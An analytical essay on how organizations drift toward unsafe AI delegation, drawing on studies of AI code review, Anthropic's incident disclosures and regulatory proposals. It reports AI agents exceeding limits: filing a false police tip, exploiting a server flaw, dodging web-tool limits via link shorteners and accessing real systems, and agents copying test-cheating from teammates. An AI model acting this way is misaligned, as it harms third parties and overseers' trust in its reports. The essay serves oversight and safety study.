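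Attention to an AI system's goals can distract from the organization around it, but that doesn't show that the risk is absent. Two companies could have the same managers, budgets and rules, and still face different dangers if one company's AI system pursued the goals it was given and the other's pursued goals of its own. The difference would lie in the AI system, which Kroll and colleagues want people to stop treating as the source of risk. They could reply that somebody in the second company still gave the system its access, probably in a hurry, and that an analyst should find out why. That is true, and it is a good reason to study both the organization and the system's goals.

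Salmon and colleagues' doubts about whether Rasmussen's methods are sufficient are useful here because they work in his tradition and have good reason to favor those methods. The hazards Rasmussen wrote about, such as oil held back by a valve, do not respond to the people controlling them. A capable AI system with its own goals might look for a way around its controls or behave differently during an inspection. If it also wrote the reports, managers would depend on the system itself for information about how dangerous it was.

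The closest human precedent is Walkerton, where officials relied on the manager's own account of the wells until another employee called the ministry. A firm that has delegated drafting, approval and monitoring to copies of one AI model may have nobody left who knows enough to report a problem to the regulator.

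## Are organizations that use AI moving toward a safety boundary?

The maintenance firm is hypothetical, but software companies now give AI the same tasks of drafting, checking and reporting. These companies are unusually easy to study because their tools log who wrote and reviewed each change.

An organization is drifting toward an accident only if someone is under pressure to save money or effort, everyday practice has changed, and the change has brought the organization nearer to the point where its work does harm. A company can be under heavy pressure without changing its practices, and it can also change nearly everything and end up safer because the new tools make fewer mistakes than people did. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 clearly shows the pressure, and it shows that practice has changed a lot in software and AI research. It is much less clear whether these changes have brought organizations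 nearer to harm.

### Pressure to produce more

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed the engineers a target of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before somebody merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened next, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

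The email is an example of Rasmussen's cost gradient. Some firms push employees harder to adopt AI tools. He and colleagues mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt them.

Yet output barely moved when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, regardless of the date, and kept rising as they used it more. The company reached its target in April 2026, when the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month, compared with 21 before the email. Developers were active about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, but the extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The target seems to have mattered mainly because it got developers to start using a tool that made it easy to produce more code.

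AI developers are under pressure too. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on the leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. He presumably asked for coordination because he thinks a company that slowed down alone would be at a significant disadvantage.

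### Who still reads the code?

At the software company, developers using AI produced changes faster than their colleagues could read them. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. AI reviewers made up for the shortage of human reviewers. The share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%.

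The total number of pull requests tripled, so percentages show only part of the change. The table converts the study's figures into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the mandate.

| What human reviewers did | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

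People still seemed to care about review, since they commented on two thirds more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes got no human review at all. Late in the study, the company made it official that some pull requests would go through AI review and automatic approval. Working without enough reviewers had gone from an informal practice to the normal one, much as a hospital can start planning for three patients per nurse.

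By the end, AI tools were writing about 90% of pull requests. The people who did review AI-written code seem to have checked it before approving it. Compared with other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

There was no sign of a collapse in quality either. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo a change after it has been merged, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues call this evidence against a *sudden* drop in quality, but they point out that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and code that is getting harder to maintain.

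A revert also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Suppose 4% of changes used to contain a serious fault, and developers noticed and reverted half of those. Now 8% contain one, but developers catch only a quarter because fewer people know the code. Developers revert 2% of all changes in both cases, but if the number of changes has also grown from 100 to 310, the number of faulty ones left in the product rises from two to about 19. These numbers are invented, and the real company may have had no such increase, but we couldn't tell from its revert rate alone.

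The study covers only one company, where conditions were unusually favourable for AI, with no limits on what developers could spend on it. The company's software helps businesses support their customers, so a missed bug is unlikely to kill anyone. The study is strong evidence that a human check weakened, but it cannot establish how much protection that check had provided.

### How much of its own research does Claude lead?

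Mistakes could matter more at the companies that use AI to build the next AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or filling in a form, as well as answering questions.)

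Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports the second figure. The company distinguishes work that AI leads from work on which it collaborates. AI makes more of the consequential decisions in work that it leads. Wheatley gives the choice of research direction as an example of such a decision.

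That is a very large shift for six months. The estimate of how far AI systems were in charge relies on ratings by Anthropic's own AI models. Those ratings may well be accurate, but people need another way to check them.

METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Its team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. The speed-up estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

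METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

More delegation moves an organization toward the boundary only if Claude's decisions are worse than the ones people would have made, or harder to correct. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment relevant to the first possibility. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Claude was improving quickly, but in April it still fell short at more than a third of these points.

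This is also an unusual case of migration because Anthropic chose the change and publishes a figure for it, whereas Rasmussen described movement that no one decides on. A deliberate change can still use up a safety margin if the company hands over decisions faster than it learns to supervise them.

### Bad news that arrives late

A company can delegate a lot to AI if it finds out quickly when something goes wrong. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures give an idea of how long finding out takes, because the company included dates for its failures.

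On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form to say it might have information on a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip ended up in the site's records as spam and never reached the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 81 days after Claude submitted it.

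The tip was one of several such actions, which Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

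The company calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. Operators at nuclear plants in the 1960s also worked around restrictions on ordinary days, to save time. Claude had no workday to shorten, but the result was similar because the restrictions that get in the way of a task are the most likely to be bypassed.

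Another failure took longer to find. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to other organizations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in them, from January. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and might have stayed unnoticed if no outsider had been due to see the records.

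Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other incident as serious. No human team could read that much, which is an advantage of AI monitoring. But Claude was reviewing the behaviour of Claude models, so any blind spot they shared would have affected both the original behaviour and the review.

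Barriers can also be missing for months. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that contractors exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than the general public, and nearly all of them would never have triggered the filters, so the filters' absence would not have affected their work.

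Anthropic features heavily here because it publishes so much, which doesn't show that other companies have fewer problems. According to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November incident report in which the research group describes AI agents attempting exploits on its website during another organization's safety evaluation. A rise in reported incidents can mean that models misbehave more, that more people use them, or that companies are looking harder.

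Anthropic tightened its practice afterwards. It cut off live web access for internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. Cook and Rasmussen would expect an organization to tighten its practice after a public failure and to relax it again after a year without another one.

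### Cheating copied from teammates

In those incidents, each model got around a restriction by itself. Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where the other agents can see one agent's shortcut. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens in such teams, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Every agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating on the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Honest agents either submitted correct code that failed or reported the fault, while agents that cheated wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test required.

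Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents sometimes cheated without a bad example to follow. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated. In teams that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 out of 68 did. Both groups were given the same rule against cheating. Describing how the check worked was enough to undermine the rule, much as staff learn which rules matter from what their supervisor approves.

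Catching cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents found a method in the record as well as permission, since honest code always failed and the record showed them code that passed.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Cheating spread within a few rounds, whereas people at NASA took years of flights to get used to damaged O-rings.

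The result is a problem for defence in depth. Suppose three agents work on a problem like this in turn. A company that tested them separately and assumed they were independent would expect all three to cheat on about one problem in 2,900. If each agent can see that the one before it cheated without consequences, the rate is 7% × 94% × 94%, or about one in 16.

But whether cheating spread depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This matters because Opus 5.5 is a newer and more capable model, and NIST, the US standards agency, describes an earlier study in which more capable models generally cheated more on impossible tests. The ranking of models may still depend on the setup, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an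 OpenAI model.

It is also unclear how long the habit lasts. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results are much better evidence on how cheating spreads than on how often it starts in real companies.

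### Are better models moving the boundary outward?

An organization can delegate more to AI systems without moving closer to an accident if those systems become more trustworthy, and there is good evidence that some have. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne summarizes Anthropic's tests for reckless actions and reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a failure rate of 0.8% on one test, compared with 25% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's automated monitoring also found that Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses.

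The size of the improvement depends on the test. When Anthropic tested for destructive actions during programming work, Mythos Preview took them in 18 to 25% of cases under one set of conditions, roughly half the rate of the older Claude Opus 4.6, which took them in 40 to 48%.

If the rate of destructive actions halves, a company can delegate somewhat more and still have fewer of them, but delegating twice as many of these tasks would bring the number back to about where it was. The "law of stretched systems" gives some reason to expect companies to respond to an improvement by delegating more.

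Greater capability, however, can increase risk, because a more capable agent's mistake can do more damage before anyone steps in. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work on tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. By November, METR had published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Capable models are also not necessarily dependable yet. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two strongest on its capability index, on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

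In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, as "very low" in high-stakes settings. In August, The Next Web reports, it raised the rating to "low". These ratings are the closest thing to a published distance from the safety boundary, and by the company's estimate that distance shrank. But the ratings are coarse, and Anthropic assigned them to itself. The change could mean that the models became more dangerous or that Anthropic learned more about them.

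### Limits that companies and governments set

A company's safety framework works as a marginal boundary. Such a limit can creep outward, but a company can also move it inward.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections against theft of the model and its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger thezvi quotes the announcement and approves of the timing, arguing that a company that might soon need such protections already needs them.

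Some developers now want limits that several companies share. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that each company commit not to pass certain levels of capability until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a matching milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, sharing the company's own data and offering to collaborate. The proposed measure of capability is how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this leaves out the later stage, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A limit on that measure could stay fixed while the models under it became much more capable.

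Rasmussen expected legislation to adapt more slowly than technology, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that governance frameworks and evaluation methods are struggling to keep pace with AI.

Company announcements probably give too flattering a picture, because companies are more eager to announce stricter rules than looser ones. A limit can also loosen without anyone rewriting it. A rule that a colleague must review every change requires about twice as many reviews when each person produces 44 changes a month instead of 21, and at the software company, review weakened.

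### The missing measurements

To find out whether organizations are getting closer to the boundary, researchers would need to know how often people let an agent act without approving each step, and whether that is changing. The available usage data don't measure this. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. But someone who delegates a consequential task may still approve every action, or may leave the agent to work unsupervised.

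The rate of serious incidents should be measured per task in which the model could have done harm, but Anthropic's assessment does not include that rate. Four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts is probably a misleadingly low rate, because Claude likely had no chance to reach an outside system in most of those transcripts.

The evidence is also a poor fit for Rasmussen's purposes because it comes from software companies and AI developers, which keep excellent logs and can reverse most of their mistakes. None of these studies follows a chemical plant, hospital or railway that is handing its checks to AI, where fewer people may be watching and a mistake may be irreversible.

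## What can keep delegation to AI within safe limits?

Hospitals, railways and chemical plants that hand checks to AI have to decide, before anyone has measured the effect, how many checks to hand over. Rasmussen's 1997 article offers some guidance, although it was about people. He compared three ways to keep practice inside the safety boundary and was pessimistic about two.

Rasmussen preferred to identify the boundary explicitly, make it visible to the people doing the work, and let them learn to cope near it, which he thought might also make the work more efficient. He expected little from widening the margin between normal work and loss of control, because people adapt and use the extra room, as drivers did with anti-lock brakes. Safety campaigns can keep work away from the boundary, but only while somebody keeps up the pressure. Working close to a known limit may be safer than demanding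 a wide margin that people under pressure will erode in unpredictable ways.

### Why people use up a margin

Whether this pessimism carries over to AI depends on why people compensate for safety measures. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that people try to keep the risk they perceive steady, a theory known as "risk homeostasis". A driver whose car brakes better would therefore go faster until driving felt as risky as before. Another researcher, Taylor, thought drivers wanted a steady level of arousal and sped up when the road became too easy. If either is right, drivers will cancel out most safety improvements unless they come to want less risk or less arousal.

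Rasmussen suspected that the apparent preference for a fixed level of risk came from looking too narrowly at accidents and errors. He thought people respond to how what they are controlling behaves, as when a driver feels the tyres begin to slip. If he was right, designers can change behaviour by changing what people can feel or see, which would explain why he put so much hope in visible boundaries.

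People who supervise AI get very little of this feedback. At the pipe-maintenance firm, an isolation plan that follows an outdated drawing looks just like a sound one. The supervisor sees plans arriving faster and hears no complaints, and both are reasons to delegate more.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) calculates the expected loss from a decision by multiplying the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of that harm. Suppose a better model cuts the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The company then compensates by dropping some checks, which raises the share of failures that cause harm from 10% to 20%. Harm follows 0.2% of decisions both before and after, so the better model has made supervision cheaper without making harm less frequent.

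Srivastava and Sah assume that the failure rate doesn't depend on how much a company automates, so managers can work on either one separately. But with compensation, the amount of automation depends on the failure rate, because managers automate more when the rate falls. Before buying a better model, a company should therefore decide how much of the improvement to keep as added safety instead of using it to automate more.

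### Knowing where the work is

Cook and Rasmussen found that most safety work tried to weaken or oppose the pressures, tighten the organization's own limits, or make a wider range of practice safe. Almost nobody tracked the operating point or tried to make its movements smaller. They thought these two tasks mattered because managers have only partial influence over the pressures, and because tightening a limit is unlikely to work while people disagree about where the operating point is. They also warned that gradual shifts in the limits could use up the gains from new technology.

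For the pipe-maintenance firm, this advice might turn into four rather ordinary practices:

- Written limits on delegation. The AI checker may approve a plan only if somebody has compared the drawing with the pipes in the past year. A scheduler can tell when a job falls outside that limit, whereas "use AI responsibly" gives the scheduler nothing to check.
- Reversible steps. The firm delegates approval at one plant first, keeps supervisors on site for a random half of the jobs there, and keeps the old procedure in working order until it has compared the two halves.
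- Spare people. A supervisor who confirms 50 plans a day has no time left when ten of them look odd. The firm needs somebody who can go and look, just as a hospital needs an empty bed.
- Reports that bypass the AI. The safety officer keeps visiting random jobs and sends the results straight to managers.

The spare supervisor's post is the hardest of these to protect, because its holder will look idle on most days and a manager looking for savings will notice. It helps to make the post a condition of delegating to AI, so that a manager who cuts it also has to return some approvals to people.

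Site visits are also a slow way to find rare mistakes. In the earlier example, the officer makes 100 visits a month but finds a dangerous plan only about every two months, even after such plans have become much more common. The officer could instead count something more common, such as any mismatch between the drawing and the pipes. If 4% of drawings have a mismatch, most of them harmless, the officer will find about four a month. The officer could notice a rise to eight within a few months, possibly before anyone got hurt.

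### Turning assumptions into indicators

The drawings matter because the firm assumed they were right when it delegated approval. Leveson argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most accidents follow a change in the assumptions on which designers based a system's safety. She wants companies to list those assumptions and watch for signs that they no longer hold. Process companies commonly count leaks to monitor risk, but those counts would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades.

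Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming a reactor with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Scientists had once shown that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst pellets inside, but the composition of the pellets later changed and nobody repeated the tests. This time the two reacted. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, the reactor exploded, and the blast and burning pellets hit two people. The changed catalyst had caused similar incidents at other Shell sites without an explosion. Somebody whose job was to ask whether the catalyst had changed since the tests could have caught the problem.

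A company that uses AI may face this question several times a year, because suppliers keep updating their models. The maintenance firm could track its assumptions like this:

| What the firm assumed when it delegated | What it can track |
|---|---|
| The drawings match the pipes | Mismatches that the safety officer finds on random visits |
| The AI system is the one staff tested | Changes to the model, its instructions or its tools since the last test |
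| Supervisors can recognize a bad plan | The share of deliberately planted mistakes they find |
| Supervisors have time to look | Minutes they spend on the riskiest plans |
| People can take the work back | How many plans a shift can check without AI in a drill |
| Somebody can stop a mistake in time | Minutes from a staged mistake to a halt |

Managers should also decide in advance at what figure they will reduce delegation. If they wait until they see the figure, they will be deciding under production pressure and may find reasons to accept the figure.

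The list should include the time needed to halt a system, because software can do a lot of damage quickly. Srivastava and Sah give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty software in August 2012 and lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff stopped it. If the losses built up evenly, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million.

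Srivastava and Sah estimate that stronger oversight would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million and better testing to $45 million. These figures are rough guesses, partly because they rely on a 98% chance of failure that the researchers calculated from this one loss and an assumed maximum. One accident isn't enough to tell how likely it was. The researchers argue more broadly that companies tend to spend too much on improving models and too little on catching failures. That may be true, but in their own example testing does slightly better than oversight.

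### Two hundred hours of review

Indicators tell managers that people are short of time, but managers still have to decide how to use the time there is. Suppose a software company's reviewers have 200 hours a week for 400 changes, or 30 minutes each. AI then doubles the number of changes to 800, which leaves 15 minutes each. (At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes per reviewer also roughly doubled.)

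The reviewers could spend 40 minutes on each of the riskiest 200 changes and six minutes on each of the other 600, for a total of about 193 hours. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well someone can identify the riskiest changes.

To see why, suppose that a reviewer who reads for 30 minutes finds 90% of the serious faults, and would find 90% of the rest in another 30. At that rate, the reviewer would find 37% in six minutes, 68% in 15 minutes, and 95% in 40 minutes. Suppose also that one change in 20 contains a serious fault.

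| How reviewers spend the week | Serious faults | Faults they miss |
|---|---|---|
| 400 changes, 30 minutes each | 20 | 2 |
| 800 changes, 15 minutes each | 40 | 13 |
| 800 changes, split by risk, with 80% of faults in the riskiest 200 | 40 | 7 |
| 800 changes, split by risk, with 25% of faults in the riskiest 200 | 40 | 19 |

The last row shows what happens if the sorting is no better than chance. With these numbers, the split beats equal time only if the riskiest quarter of the changes contains more than about 54% of the faults. If an AI system does the sorting, somebody should check how often serious faults turn up in the changes it classified as safe.

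Even good sorting leaves more than three times as many missed faults as before. Getting back to two missed faults a week would take about 520 hours of human review, because the remaining faults get harder to find. An AI reviewer could make up the difference if it caught about 70% of the faults that people miss after good sorting. An AI reviewer with an excellent overall score may not manage this, since much of the score could come from faults that people would have found anyway.

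The split also leaves the team less than seven hours to spare. Another 67 ordinary changes a week, a rise of about 8%, would use that up. The company would then have to choose between shortening reviews again and accepting fewer changes. A written limit that makes changes wait when review time runs out will slow releases, which managers will dislike. Without one, reviews will get shorter, because nobody sees until later the faults that a shorter review lets through.

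The team can measure reviewers' detection rate by planting 50 known faults a month and removing them before release. Reviewers who catch 90% of the faults miss five in an average month. If managers investigate whenever reviewers miss ten or more, they will get a false alarm in about one month in 40 while detection stays at 90%. If detection falls to 70%, close to what the rule above predicts for 15-minute reviews, they have a 96% chance of noticing in any one month. If it falls only to 85%, the chance is about 21%.

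Even that smaller fall lets 50% more faults reach customers. The team would have to pool a year of results to detect it about as reliably as the larger one. Migration usually proceeds through small declines, and an indicator like this is much better at catching a sudden change than a slow one. Planting more faults would help, but it would also take up review time, and reviewers may learn to recognize the planted ones. The team also has to keep separate counts for long and short reviews, or a good result in one group will hide a bad result in the other. If the AI model that writes the changes also creates the planted faults, the test may leave out the kinds of fault that model misses.

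### A code of conduct for models

Some proposals would constrain the AI system itself. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced a team to build subordinate, controllable systems, an approach the division describes as "humanist". Microsoft later published a draft code of conduct for its models, in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail a task if it can finish only by working around a rule.

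A model that followed this code would not tend to reach a result by the easiest available route, which is the closest thing AI has to an effort gradient. It would also improve feedback, because people learn that a restriction conflicts with a task when the model stops and reports it. If the model got around the restriction instead, the task would look finished and nobody would learn of the conflict.

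This leaves more work unfinished for people who are already short of time. Some of them will loosen the rule that caused the failure or switch to a model that finishes the task. The code also has to change what models do. In Vaid's experiments, most agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat despite a clear instruction not to. Training a model on a code may work better than putting a rule in its instructions. However, Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

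### Limits that companies share

A single company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman addressed this problem in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. A week earlier, Pachocki had proposed a text-prediction measure, which Kaplan criticized. Stanciuc (2026) identifies the measure as perplexity in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

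An agreement like this would weaken the competitive pressure behind the cost gradient, since no member would fall behind another by waiting. It would also remove some of the benefits that OpenAI credits to competition, such as faster progress and protection against the concentration of power. Companies that refused to join would gain an advantage, so members would face growing pressure to leave.

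The limits are meant to be "evolving". *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the proposal, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, because a limit that moves only after safeguards improve still restrains anyone waiting for them to improve. But the description would be fair if each company judged its own safeguards. Marginal boundaries tend to move outward in years without accidents, and the proposal would allow this one to move.

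The proposal also does not limit delegation itself, so a company can stay below a capability limit and still hand over one function after another. The pipe-maintenance firm got into trouble by stopping its site visits, which it could have done without ever using a more capable model.

### Approval, and evaluators inside companies

Two US bills from December 2026 would give the government a larger role in these decisions. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

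Requiring approval before release adds a barrier and changes the cost gradient, because a company that skimps on safety may have to wait longer to sell its product. It also delays models that turn out to be harmless, and the length of the delay depends on the evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a different plan, in which a federal centre called CAISI would test models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute concluded that such a check constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It counts roughly five frontier companies. If each released a model every two months, the evaluators would have to finish one every 12 days.

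Under a strict approval rule, a shortage of evaluators would delay releases instead of letting untested models through. That is safer, but companies would then press the evaluators to hurry. The MONITOR Act relies on independent organizations for testing. If developers can choose and pay these testers, the testers could end up like the classification societies in shipping, which had to certify ships for owners who influenced them. The same risk applies to the external safety auditors that the White House has told frontier developers to hire by 31 December.

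Approval at release also misses what happens before and after it. Companies first use new models internally, sometimes to build the next ones, and customers keep delegating long after approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would also test models before internal use. The Act would mainly improve feedback, because the government would no longer depend on a company's own account of its models. At Moerdijk, Dutch inspectors had to rely mostly on documents. Leveson describes how, on their annual visits, they checked that Shell had the right written procedures but made only a few spot checks on whether anyone used them.

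Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than that, but they may get used to warning signs, as NASA's engineers did with O-ring damage. Rotating the evaluators would help, but the new ones would know the company less well. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also favours monitors inside AI companies, as long as they are independent and can report the risks they find.

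The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on the task that Cook and Rasmussen thought everyone neglected. Under the draft, CAISI could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, which would make the movements of the operating point smaller. It could also require them to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would set a minimum for human control. Both powers could delay useful research, and "meaningful" will be hard to define. The six-minute reviews in the software example would satisfy a rule that a person must review every change, but they find little more than a third of the faults.

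The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This would make careless delegation more expensive, but only when somebody discovers the harm and traces it to a model. Fear of lawsuits could make companies less willing to publish incident reports like those Anthropic released in 2026. The sponsors plan to make incident reporting compulsory and to enforce the law with civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

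Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, while Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose sharply in six months. The power to halt a dangerous model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, but regulators can use it well only if someone tells them that something is wrong.
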